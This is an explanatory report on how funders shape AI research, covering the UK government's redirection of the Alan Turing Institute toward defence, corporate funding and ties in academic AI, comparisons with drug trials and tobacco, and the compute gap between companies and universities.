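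Staff alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding if it did not focus more on defence, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025).

Kyle justified his involvement by pointing to the institute's reliance on public money, and he wanted the reforms to reduce that reliance from 2026–27. This is hard to reconcile with his demand that the institute rebuild itself around the needs of the armed forces, which will probably make it harder to attract funders such as medical charities.

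Kyle also offered to place more defence and security staff inside the institute and to supply it with "high-quality research problems". Officials would therefore provide some of the research questions, which Bush had wanted to leave to scientists.

Some people outside government supported the change. Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir UK, told the BBC it was a good idea because the country was in "an AI arms race against our adversaries". Palantir has supplied data software to the British armed forces, so he was not a neutral judge, but ministers in several countries make the same argument.

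### The reply, the complaint and the resignation

The institute gave way within about six weeks. On 15 August, Innes and Gurr replied that it would "step up" its work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, and called this its duty "at this time of national need". The Stack reported that a new working group of government officials and institute staff would meet regularly. Innes and Gurr said health and environment research would continue where it could support "the government's missions" and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. Gurr also maintained that defence should not be the "sole focus", according to Technology Magazine's *Alan Turing Institute Faces Backlash Over Defence AI Push*.

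A study of how an AI system treats benefit claimants, for example, might fail both parts of that condition. A minister may not want the study because the government owns the system, and a company may not want it because the company sold the system.

By then, staff had complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. According to press reports, they warned that the institute was in danger of collapse, accused its leaders of misusing public money and said that the trustees had failed to give direction. The institute had recently told around 50 of its more than 400 employees that they might lose their jobs.

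UKRI, the institute's main funder, had received an earlier anonymous staff complaint and passed it to the institute's own whistleblowing team. UKRI told Civil Society that it did not investigate directly because the institute is an independent legal entity. Yet a minister was telling the institute what to research at the time. The institute said an independent investigation of the complaint had found no concerns. According to the recruitment site AcademicJobs, the Charity Commission gave the institute formal advice in March 2026 and closed the case, but continued to monitor governance.

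Innes announced her resignation on 4 September 2025. In Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025), she said that the transformation was nearly finished and that it was the right time for new leadership. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in a cabinet reshuffle that month. In an answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), the science minister, Lord Vallance, told Parliament on 18 September that the government was still working to deliver Kyle's vision.

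### Which work ended, survived or grew

Computer Weekly reported that by the autumn the institute had closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that did not fit its new direction, close to the 82 that Girolami had implied in April. Kyle's letter probably affected which projects survived, and what replaced the others, more than how many ended. The total includes both projects that had finished and projects that managers stopped early.

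The institute's defence and security work clearly grew. It started a new mission to protect power, transport and other essential services from cyberattacks. It commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commander, to advise the trustees on how to support the government's defence plans, and promised to deepen its existing partnerships with the security services and armed forces. It also kept its centres for defence AI, for cyber defence, and for emerging technology and security. The last of these studies policy, so some policy research survived, but the part that most visibly did so serves national security.

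Health and environment research survived at first. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd, a government minister, told Parliament that they were still two of the institute's three grand challenges, according to Parallel Parliament. Health now looks less secure. In October 2026 the institute advertised a senior post, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, and described its main areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research. The advertisement is weak evidence that the health programme has closed, but a year earlier it would probably have mentioned health.

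It is harder to establish what happened to research on ethics and regulation, because the published total of 78 projects is not broken down by subject. The most direct evidence comes from a staff meeting after Innes resigned, where the institute's leaders allegedly told employees that "digital society and policy" did not interest ministers, according to Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). In its public statements that summer, the institute promised to continue work on health and the environment but did not promise the same for ethics. Ethics had not been one of the three grand challenges even before Kyle's letter, so it was already easier to cut.

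Some technical safety research may grow. The scientist the institute has advertised for would lead a team that builds language models for Britain, and the institute says this work will also provide interpretability research and "independent evaluation". It argues that reliance on foreign models limits how closely the country can examine the most advanced systems. This is a fair point, since people who have trained a model are usually better at finding flaws in one.

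But the institute mainly means independence from foreign companies. Its evaluators would still depend on the British government, and whoever takes the advertised scientist job might have to work in classified settings, where researchers can't publish freely. The same team would also both build and assess models, so it could judge its own less reliably than an American company's.

### The 2026 reviews

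UKRI published another review, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, at the start of April 2026. The panel again found "clear evidence of scientific excellence", but concluded that the institute's strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". After a formal review, the institute's main funder was now backing much the same direction as Kyle's letter, which had come from one politician who had since moved on.

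The panel also wanted clearer priorities, better governance and an agreed way of measuring value for money. It called on the institute to restore external scientific advice and scrutiny, which suggests these had lapsed. This advice could partly offset pressure from officials, because outside scientists can object when a project has political backing but little scientific merit.

The leadership had changed almost completely by the summer. Gurr had just left to chair Britain's competition regulator when the review came out, and George Williamson was due to take over as chief executive in May, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute 'not yet satisfactory'*. UKRI gave the institute until September 2026 to prepare a plan and measures of its success, which independent assessors would then examine.

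On 30 November, reviewers reported "positive progress" on value for money and judged the institute to be on the right trajectory, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). This is good news for the institute's survival. But value for money depends on what the buyer wants, so an institute can improve by that measure while giving the public less independent advice about AI.

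### Was the government right to intervene?

The government had a reasonable case for narrowing the institute's work. The institute had 104 projects and a little over 400 employees, or about four per project, including administrative staff. Two reviews, one of them before Kyle's letter, found problems with how it was run. Its chief executive also wanted fewer projects. Taxpayers paid for most of the institute, and the science department argued that ministers should therefore have "some kind of input".

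Kyle also wanted the institute to do research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do. This is a good test for a national institute. Some defence work passes it, since a single university would struggle to handle secret data from the electricity grid. Independent advice on regulation also passes, since companies are no more likely to pay for it than for independent tests of their models.

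Critics objected mainly to the institute's new focus on defence. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, called the near-exclusive focus a "perversion" of the institute's original mission, though he did not think defence work was wrong in itself. He said the country needed a source of "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI, and accused the government of using defence as cover for a management failure. Harin Sellahewa, a computing professor at the University of Buckingham, warned that the change could exclude many academics from the institute's work.

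Clement-Jones is right that bad management and the choice of subject are separate problems. Poor governance is a reason to replace trustees or executives, and a scattered portfolio is a reason to close projects, but neither is a reason to focus the remaining projects on defence. An institute devoted to testing medical AI, for example, could have been just as focused. The case for choosing defence rests on the government's view that the world has become more dangerous, and elected ministers are entitled to spend public money on that basis.

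The redirection makes the institute a less credible adviser on some of the government's most important uses of AI. If the army wanted to buy software that recommends targets, many people would want a technically skilled outsider to check it. Researchers who work with defence officials every day and depend on them for their next grant would struggle to fill that role.

Britain still has some public research on AI risk, because the government also runs the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and funds outside researchers. But the institute is part of the government, so it can't easily replace an independent charity as a critic of government policy.

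### How far the case applies to universities

A dominant funder can change an institute's direction without cutting its budget. Kyle mostly just had to tell the trustees that future funding depended on the changes he wanted. The trustees could legally have refused, but they would then have needed a plan to pay more than 400 employees. Judged by the five tests of independence, the institute's weakness is that the government both funds the work and can punish the people who do it.

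The reported dispute was about which subjects to research. The reports contain no example of a minister blocking a paper or asking anyone to change a result.

An ordinary university would be harder to redirect this way because it has tuition fees and many separate funders. The British government got much of what it wanted from the Turing by sending a letter, whereas the Trump administration had to put grants across many subjects at risk to put pressure on the University of California.

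A university laboratory can still be in the Turing's position if one ministry or company pays most of its staff. The university's other income protects those staff only if the university is willing to spend it on them. The new publicly funded AI laboratories at Oxford and University College London may depend on that willingness if ministers change their minds.

Other researchers can also put pressure on an institution. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean science university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. In April more than 50 AI researchers from around the world, led by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, announced a boycott. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until its president promised the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president, Shin Sung-chul, gave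 that promise and said KAIST had no intention of building such weapons. The researchers ended the boycott within days.

The boycotters did not fund KAIST, but they had influence because it cared about its reputation and its foreign partners. They asked for much less than Kyle did. KAIST could keep the centre and its partnership with Hanwha, and if Shin's account of its plans was accurate, it did not have to give up any research.

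## How does company money affect academic AI research?

Technology companies have more influence over particular professors, students and laboratories than over whole universities. These people and groups may rely on companies for research money, access to models and data, or their next job. Very few universities depend on a technology company as much as the Alan Turing Institute depended on the British government, which could redirect the institute because it supplied most of its income.

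### How much companies pay

Businesses funded just under 5% of computer science research at US universities in the 2024 fiscal year, or about $188 million, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics table *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*. By this measure, computer science depends less on company money than the health sciences, where businesses funded 8% of research, or aerospace engineering, where they funded 10%.

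The AI boom hasn't obviously changed the share of university research that businesses fund. Across all fields, businesses supplied 5.5% of university research spending in 2014 ($3.7 billion of $67.3 billion), according to NCSES, and 5.4% in 2024. In an analysis for SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, Gowder found that business was the only funding source that did not grow in 2024 after adjusting for inflation.

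These figures leave out a lot, though. NCSES's *Higher Education Research and Development Survey*, which universities fill in, defines business funding as money from for-profit organisations. Universities must report money from a company's nonprofit foundation as nonprofit funding, a gift that the donor designates for research under "other sources", and an unrestricted gift under their own funds. They leave out new buildings and research that professors do elsewhere if it doesn't pass through the university's accounts.

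If every dollar that computer science received from nonprofits and "other sources" had come from technology companies, company money would come to about $406 million, or 10% of the total. The real amount of company money in those two categories must be much lower, because they also include money from ordinary charities, other universities and foreign governments. But the table doesn't show how much of the universities' own spending started as unrestricted company gifts, and it can't show what free use of a company's models or cloud computers is worth to a laboratory.

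Companies announce some of their grants, which gives a sense of the usual scale. In October 2026, Georgia Tech (2026) announced a $5 million commitment from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, to help scientists around the country use AI. The university received $2.25 million for the first year. The same month, Meta offered $2 million in grants and access to its latest models to researchers at five American universities working on problems such as identifying heart failure early. In November, OpenAI committed $2 million to an international network that studies how AI affects children, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026).

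These sums are tiny compared with federal research budgets, but they can matter a great deal to their recipients. If Meta split its money evenly, each university would receive $400,000, which could pay for several doctoral students.

Joint institutes can also depend on companies much more than the national average suggests. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that the Vector Institute in Toronto, one of the three institutes that Canada's AI strategy supports, got about a third of its funding from industry. The institute's faculty has included a Google vice president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia.

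In a campus-wide product deal, a university pays a company to provide staff and students with a chatbot. Some partnerships cover both teaching and research, such as the one described in Bodleian Libraries' *Oxford and OpenAI launch collaboration to advance research and education*. Even a product deal that funds no research could give the company some influence, because once thousands of people on a campus use its chatbot every day, administrators have a contract to renew and perhaps a discount to protect. A professor who tests that chatbot would have no reason to mention the contract in her paper, and may not know its terms.

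### Who takes the money, and what happens to their papers?

Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They found that 77 had received such money at some point and 72 had not. The other 118 had published too little information to tell.

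The headline figure of 52% covers only the professors whose funding is known. The true share could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the other 118 had ever taken company money, to 73%, if all of them had.

The figures rise when the definition is broader. Abdalla and Abdalla also counted doctoral funding from companies and any past work for them, including internships. By that standard, 84% of the professors with known histories had a tie to a large technology company, as did 32 of the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI. The two researchers also found that 10 of 17 opinion articles on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with such a tie.

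Abdalla and Abdalla studied four elite universities before ChatGPT existed, so their results are a poor guide to the average department today. They also counted a small award from ten years ago the same as a large current grant. They showed that company ties were common among the professors they studied, but they did not compare the findings of professors with and without ties.

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify each paper's funders. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Public bodies and nonprofits funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. These figures are minimums because researchers sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder. The data end in 2022, just as the current chatbot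 boom was beginning.

Company-funded papers are cited more often. Half of them had at least 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. But companies may choose researchers who would have written influential papers anyway. Company-backed projects also produce widely used software, such as PyTorch, Meta's tool for building AI models, and researchers who use the software cite the paper that introduced it. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and say that funding therefore accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations. They should have squared the correlation, which gives just under 2%.

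Some of their more striking claims are also weak. They say that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. These percentages appear to come from dividing each group's *h-index* by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a paper with other funding needed 893. The calculation also tends to favor small groups, because an h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers.

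The "greater insularity" in the title is also hard to find in the results. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers only about 2 percentage points more than average, and this tendency to cite their own group was even stronger among papers with public or nonprofit funding and among papers with no funding. Gnewuch and Ruas also found that company-funded papers cite more recent work than papers with other funding, but only by about seven weeks on average.

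Academics can rely on companies without receiving money from them. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) took a random sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing, and recorded the models, datasets and earlier results that each paper relied on most. They found that 87 papers used a pretrained model, and companies had produced nearly all of these models. Academic teams used them as often as company teams did.

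Aitken and colleagues also found that companies were behind these key sources at least three times as often as expected. They based their expectation on the main archive of language research, where 13% of 2022 papers had a company author. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the archive holds papers of every standard and people mostly build on the best ones. In the sample, 44 of the 100 papers had a company author. Even so, academic language research probably could not carry on as usual without industry. Aitken and colleagues say that their study does not prove that companies have captured the field.

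### How funding could change the research

A company could influence academic work by choosing whom to fund, shaping the questions researchers ask, restricting what they publish, or giving them a reason to keep quiet. Only restrictions on publication require the company to interfere with a study already under way.

A company's choice of which studies to fund can make the research it pays for look very different from other research, even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose professors propose many studies of a company's chatbot, half looking for faults and half looking for useful applications. A study that looks for faults reports a serious one 60% of the time, and a study of applications does so 10% of the time. If the company and a public agency each pay for 20 studies, but the company mostly picks studies of applications, the company's studies will probably report fewer serious faults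 than the agency's.

| | Company | Public agency |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that look for faults | 4 | 10 |
| Studies of applications | 16 | 10 |
| Papers likely to report a serious fault | 4 × 0.6 + 16 × 0.1 = 4 | 10 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.1 = 7 |
| Share of papers | 20% | 35% |

Company-funded researchers would report serious faults much less often, even though the company never changed a result. Someone who checked all their papers would find nothing wrong. If the researchers also withheld half of their critical findings, only 2 of the remaining 18 papers, or 11%, would report a serious fault.

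Whether the public is worse off depends on what would have happened without the company's money. If only the agency's 20 studies would have been done, the company's grants would increase the number of critical papers from 7 to 11, though critical papers would be a smaller share of the total. But if the agency would have paid for all 40 studies, there would have been 14 critical papers, so the company's funding would leave the public with 3 fewer.

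Companies and wealthy donors choose carefully which researchers to fund. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a report in *The Intercept* that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should support. This is ordinary behaviour for a donor. Public agencies also choose whom to fund, but they usually rely on peer review, while a company can pick a professor because an employee likes her work.

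Companies can even affect who gets public money. Kirkham (2022) points out in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* that many public agencies prefer applicants who have an industrial partner. He notes that Microsoft Research was a listed partner on more than £340 million of grants from EPSRC, the British agency that also funds the Turing. That figure is the value of the grants, not Microsoft's contribution. A professor whom no company wants to work with therefore gets no company grant and may also have a weaker application for a public one.

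The best evidence that companies shape researchers' questions comes from interviews. Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) spoke to 90 academics in university AI networks in the United States, Britain and Australia for *A study of industry influence in the field of AI research*. Some said they had adjusted their research to fit what companies wanted. Others kept their research much the same but described it in terms that would appeal to companies. One humanities scholar had chosen to build "a research agenda that could get funded" instead of freely following their own interests.

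Several of the academics worried more about companies losing interest in their work than about companies interfering with it. Universities and national funders had encouraged this worry by rewarding partnerships with industry, and people on short contracts felt they needed such partnerships to have a career at all. Berman and colleagues do not say how many people gave each answer, and they found some of their participants through other participants. The interviews are good evidence that academics adapt to company interests, but they can't show how common this is.

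Subject matter also differed somewhat in Aitken and colleagues' sample. Of the 50 papers with only academic authors, 11 analysed how an existing model or method works, compared with 5 of the 44 papers with a company author. The numbers are small, and academics may choose this work because it needs less computing power. But this research is also likely to reveal faults in a model somebody else has built.

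Companies fund research on subjects that could reflect badly on them as well as on flattering ones. Google.org's grant to Georgia Tech and Meta's grants mostly support using AI for science and medicine, which helps to advertise the technology. But OpenAI also funds research on harm that its own products might cause to children. According to EconoTimes, the participating teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative and inconclusive findings.

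Some sponsored research agreements let a company delay a paper. A company can also withhold the data researchers need for their next study. Some experiments on a social network are possible only if the company that runs it agrees to change what users see. Kirkham argues that researchers who get this kind of help know the company can withdraw it.

Company employees usually have much less freedom than professors. Abdalla and Abdalla report that leaked documents show Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. A university professor who writes a paper with a Google scientist may have to accept the company's edits or lose her co-author, and her university's rules may not prevent this.

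Self-censorship is the hardest effect of company money to detect, because a researcher who drops an awkward project leaves no record of it. Abdalla and Abdalla noted that the Vector Institute had said little about ethical problems caused by its funders, but they accepted that there might be other reasons. A better example comes from the tobacco industry. Law students at the University of Toronto helped bring about criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Imperial Tobacco then stopped funding the law faculty's annual conference, which it had regularly supported. Anyone at the faculty with another company-funded event would have seen that offending a sponsor could end its support.

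Some subjects leave more room for this kind of pressure than others. In October 2026, OpenAI pledged $5 million towards paying mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research, after a backlash from mathematicians reported in Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026). The money is part of a $15 million effort with Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a charity that supports mathematics and science, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). OpenAI had put AI-written manuscripts online, and 719 remained after it withdrew three.

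OpenAI is therefore helping to pay the people who will check its work. This conflict of interest is less serious than it would normally be, because a proof is either right or wrong and other mathematicians can check it without anyone's permission. A mathematician who approved a false proof to please OpenAI would be taking a big risk with her reputation. The funding could still affect which manuscripts people check first, or how important they say the results are. In research on whether chatbots harm teenagers, reasonable people can disagree about what to measure and how much harm is too much, so a funder's wishes could have much more effect.

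### What drug trials can teach

None of the main studies of company money in AI compares the findings of similar papers with different funders. Medical researchers have made this comparison for trials of drugs and medical devices. The Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that reviews medical evidence, combined many of these studies and found that trials sponsored by the manufacturer more often reported favourable results and conclusions. The usual checks for poor methods, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments at random, did not explain the difference.

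A drug company can get a favourable result without falsifying anything. It can compare its new drug with a low dose of a rival's, measure the outcomes most likely to improve, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. It may also be good at predicting which drugs will work, and pay for large trials of only those.

The comparison works best for studies that test a company's own AI model. A sponsor could ask researchers to compare its newest chatbot with a rival's old one, or choose questions that suit its model. It could pay for a test of how well the model diagnoses patients, but not of how it responds to suicidal people. A careful reader might find nothing wrong with the published paper and still come away with too good an impression of the model.

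The comparison with drug trials works less well for AI research in general. Most AI papers don't test a sponsor's product, so it's often unclear what a favourable result would be. If a company pays for research on a new training method and it works, the paper helps the company's rivals too. Companies also fund a large share of drug trials, because they need the results to get their products approved, but they funded only about a tenth of the AI conference papers that Gnewuch and Ruas studied.

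Anyone with an account can usually repeat a test of a chatbot within hours, while repeating a drug trial may take years. But a company may replace the chatbot before anyone repeats the test, whereas a drug stays the same. Medicine also has public registers where researchers record trials before they start, so outsiders can notice when a trial's results are never published. AI researchers have no comparable register for tests of models.

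A similar study should be possible for AI. Researchers could collect papers that test companies' models, group them by research question, and have people who don't know who funded each paper judge how favourable it is. They could then compare company-funded papers with the rest. This wouldn't capture questions that nobody studied, but it would be much better evidence than citation counts.

Abdalla and Abdalla mainly compare technology companies with the tobacco industry. In the 1950s, tobacco companies set up a body to fund independent research on smoking and health. Lawyers usually controlled its money, and they refused to fund proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous. They preferred research that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and the companies later told juries about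 all the universities they had supported.

The tobacco industry's history shows that funding can mislead the public even when most of the research is sound. But internal documents released in lawsuits revealed the tobacco companies' intentions, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that technology companies intend to mislead anyone. They also accept that technology has probably done more good than harm, which few people would say of cigarettes. They argue that company money distorts research even if nobody intends it to. That is plausible, but the tobacco case can't establish it, because the tobacco companies intended the distortion.

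Technology companies also cite funding as a reason for doubt when it suits them. Google once questioned the work of the Campaign for Accountability, a group that had criticised it, on the grounds that Oracle, a rival, had funded the group. The same reasoning would justify looking carefully at research that favours Google when Google has funded it.

### Second jobs, shares and graduates

*Dual appointments*, in which professors work part of the week for a company, may be a more important financial tie than grants. A research grant mostly pays for students and equipment, so it doesn't make the professor rich, but a dual appointment comes with a second salary and sometimes shares.

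Shares in a start-up can be worth much more than a salary. A professor who owns 1% of a company worth $500 million has $5 million on paper, and a single bad safety report could reduce that considerably. She has a financial interest in the company's success even if it never funds her laboratory. She could also gain if its competitors fail, so her criticism of a rival's model needs as much scrutiny as her praise of her own company's.

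A professor who spends two days a week at an AI company will probably understand its models much better than her university colleagues do, and she may hear about problems the company hasn't published. But she may also have agreed to keep them confidential, in which case the public gets little benefit from what she knows.

Universities can own shares as well. Stanford, for example, received Google shares in return for licensing the search technology that two of its doctoral students had developed. Many universities also put part of their *endowment*, the pool of donated money they invest for the long term, into venture capital funds that buy stakes in start-ups, which may include AI companies. A professor usually doesn't know what the endowment holds, so these investments are unlikely to affect how she tests a model. They are more of a concern when university leaders have to decide whether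 to defend her against an angry company.

Donors from outside the technology industry can still have a financial interest in AI. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, said in Times Higher Education's *Academic minds ‘vital’ as fears grow over ‘out of control’ AI* (2023) that a £150 million donation from Stephen Schwarzman had kept Oxford's work free of financial ties to AI companies. Schwarzman runs the investment firm Blackstone, which has since invested heavily in data centres. Because he made the gift in 2019, he has far less leverage over the institute than a funder has over a laboratory that needs a new grant every year.

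Students and junior researchers often have a stake in a company before they work for it. Many doctoral students intern at technology companies, and Kirkham says most of those in computer science go on to jobs in industry. A student who hopes to join a company has a good reason not to attack its products. Her supervisor may also hesitate, because a professor who can place students at leading companies finds it easier to recruit good students.

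Recent reports differ on how strongly industry attracts AI researchers. Gnewuch and Ruas cite research that used publication records to follow AI researchers at five top institutions and found that about a quarter moved to industry. But the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and the new graduates took jobs in academia rather than industry, according to a more recent source, Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), which summarizes Stanford University's annual report on AI. The summary calls this a notable reversal.

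Both findings may be right, because they describe different people. New graduates can take a university post and leave for a company three years later, and a study would miss the move unless it followed them for long enough. The summary probably also means that universities absorbed the increase in graduates, not that every graduate stayed in academia. The figures end in 2024, before the federal cuts began, so they are weak evidence of what a student who finishes in 2026 will do.

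A researcher who leaves a university for industry may keep doing useful safety work, since companies employ many safety researchers and give them better access to the models. But the public loses someone who could test those models from outside the company, and the loss is greatest when few others know how to do it.

### What universities get in return

Academics have a good case for taking company money. Aitken and colleagues cite earlier research that found academics with industry funding publish more, and that the money let them study newer and more interesting topics. Companies may well have picked academics who were already the most productive, but the finding still makes it hard to claim that company money generally ruins research.

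Companies also know things that universities don't. A professor trying to reduce a medical chatbot's mistakes would benefit from seeing which ones real patients run into, and usually only the company has those records. Without its help, she might spend years on a problem that never comes up in practice. Kirkham, who is very critical of company influence, accepts that companies contribute expertise, student training, and research that would otherwise be impossible.

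He would let universities take the money, but they would stop counting it when deciding whom to promote, and would charge companies a higher overhead to pay for research that companies are unlikely to fund. Abdalla and Abdalla are more sympathetic to separating researchers from industry altogether, as some people have proposed in medicine. This would work badly for AI at the moment because so much academic research depends on models that companies have built. Separation makes more sense for a small number of people whose job is to evaluate those models.

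Company money can also help a laboratory survive if an official cancels its federal grants, but only if the laboratory does not depend too heavily on any single funder. A group that replaces one large federal grant with one large grant from OpenAI is still vulnerable, now to commercial rather than political decisions.

### The pull of federal cuts

Many American universities now have a stronger reason to look for company money. Quinn (2026) reports in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that NSF was more than a billion dollars behind its usual pace of awarding grants in September 2026, with nine days left in the fiscal year. In *Universities Are the Second‑Largest Funders of Research*, an article for the Association of American Universities, Agarwal argues that universities can't make up for federal cuts out of their own funds.

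Even Harvard, which has more money of its own than almost any other university, is looking to companies for research funding. Its research costs about $1.5 billion a year. Before the current dispute with the Trump administration, federal agencies paid roughly $700 million of this, foundations and companies $300 million, and Harvard the rest, according to Harvard Magazine's *As Federal Funding Slows, Harvard Invests $150 Million in Faculty Research* (2026). New federal research funding to Harvard has fallen by about 20% since 2025. If the federal money it spends on research eventually falls by the same proportion, Harvard will lose about $140 million a year.

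At the end of September 2026, Harvard announced a $150 million research fund, which would cover a loss of that size for only about 13 months. John Shaw, who oversees research at the university, said the main goal was to invest in promising fields and make Harvard's researchers "competitive in a funding landscape that is changing", rather than to fill the gap. Part of the plan is to attract money from industry.

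Harvard will divide $100 million of the fund among its 12 schools, roughly in proportion to the federal research money each one spends. The schools can use it for basic and applied research, and the medical school plans to spend part of its share on AI computing. This part of the fund could support researchers whose work a company or government minister might dislike.

The remaining $50 million is more closely tied to what outside funders might support. Some will support new projects in neuroscience, immunology, and energy and climate, with awards of $275,000 to $600,000 a year. Some will go to a programme that funds projects for two years if they serve the public and have a good chance of later attracting money from companies or philanthropists. That programme gave $4.9 million to 20 projects in its first year, or about $245,000 each. Harvard will also pay for projects that test whether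 new inventions are ready to become products.

This kind of seed money puts safety testers at the same disadvantage as the White House's preference for projects with outside contributions. A team that builds an AI tool for hospitals can point to likely buyers, while a team that tests hospital chatbots for dangerous mistakes usually can't. Harvard's choice between them could depend on what companies are likely to pay for, even before a company has offered money.

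## How far do academics depend on others for computing power?

Companies pay for only a small part of computer science research at universities, but they build nearly all of the best-known AI models. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, companies built 87 of the 95 notable models released in 2025, and academics built one. Companies and academics built five together, and other organisations built two.

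Academics can't train most such models because they lack *compute*, the processing power used to train, run or study AI. Compute comes mainly from GPUs, chips first designed for computer graphics that can do many calculations at once. A university group that needs more GPUs than it has must borrow them from a government or a company, or start from a model somebody else trained.

The count of models is still a poor measure of research. Epoch AI, a research group, compiles the list by hand and picks models for reasons such as record performance, historical importance or many citations. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. Epoch also keeps adding older models, so an academic model from 2025 could join the list later if enough researchers cite it.

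The list also leaves out most of what academics produce, because it counts only models. If a professor discovers how users can word prompts to get past a popular chatbot's safety rules, she gets no credit on the list, though the company that built the chatbot does. FlashAttention, a method that makes language models run much faster, came largely from researchers at Stanford, but it isn't counted either.

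Academics look much stronger when measured by their number of papers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 about large general-purpose models. About three quarters of them had a senior author at a university or similar institution.

### How the compute divide opened

In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, with a model trained on two GPUs made for video games. The win convinced researchers that neural networks would improve a great deal with more computing power. Technology companies could buy that power much more easily than universities.

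Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, named the resulting gap the "compute divide". Using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, they compared AI conferences with others in the field, which the 2012 result had affected much less, to estimate who would have published at the AI conferences without that result.

Large technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this estimate predicted. Universities ranked in the world's top 50 published 40 more, while those ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. So the early divide separated rich universities from poorer ones as well as companies from universities. The evidence that compute caused this divide is weaker, because it comes from the words in the papers. Companies were also hiring professors and collecting data that nobody else had.

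A few years later, the gap between companies and even the best universities was plain. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) looked at the quarter of notable models that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2021, teams with company authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did.

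Besiroglu and colleagues also found that academics were turning to models that companies had given away. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers on BERT or related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. The researchers worried that academics would examine the largest models less closely as a result, and they wanted governments to reserve public compute for work that companies neglect, including interpretability, safety and security.

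The divide has probably widened since. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025), which covers high-performance computing at more than 50 institutions, estimates that capacity grows about 18% a year at universities and about 78% a year in industry. At those rates, the ratio of industry capacity to university capacity grows by half every year and nearly eightfold in five years.

### What a typical researcher can use

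The most quoted figures on academic GPUs come from a survey of just 50 researchers at 35 institutions, which Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues ran in April 2024 for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). Most respondents were doctoral students reached through social media and academic chat groups. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their university's machines three out of five or lower.

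Universities can save money by buying machines instead of renting them. Khandelwal and colleagues report that a machine with eight A100s, a common research GPU, cost less than $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. If the machine runs constantly for those five years, buying costs about $0.57 per GPU-hour and renting costs about $1.86. The purchase price excludes electricity and staff, so the true gap is smaller. Renting is still better for a group that needs a hundred GPUs for one week.

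Newer and larger evidence supports the figure of four GPUs. Hao and colleagues found that the median accepted paper used four, and the 229 researchers they surveyed described similar resources. Papers on *pre-training*, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, used significantly more GPUs than papers on later stages. But university and company papers did not differ clearly in how many GPUs they used.

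Accepted papers can understate how much compute matters, because they only show the experiments that people managed to run, and a researcher with four GPUs designs a project for four GPUs. The published numbers are also unreliable. Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used, and when Hao and colleagues surveyed the researchers behind 140 papers that did, 46% said they had used more than they reported.

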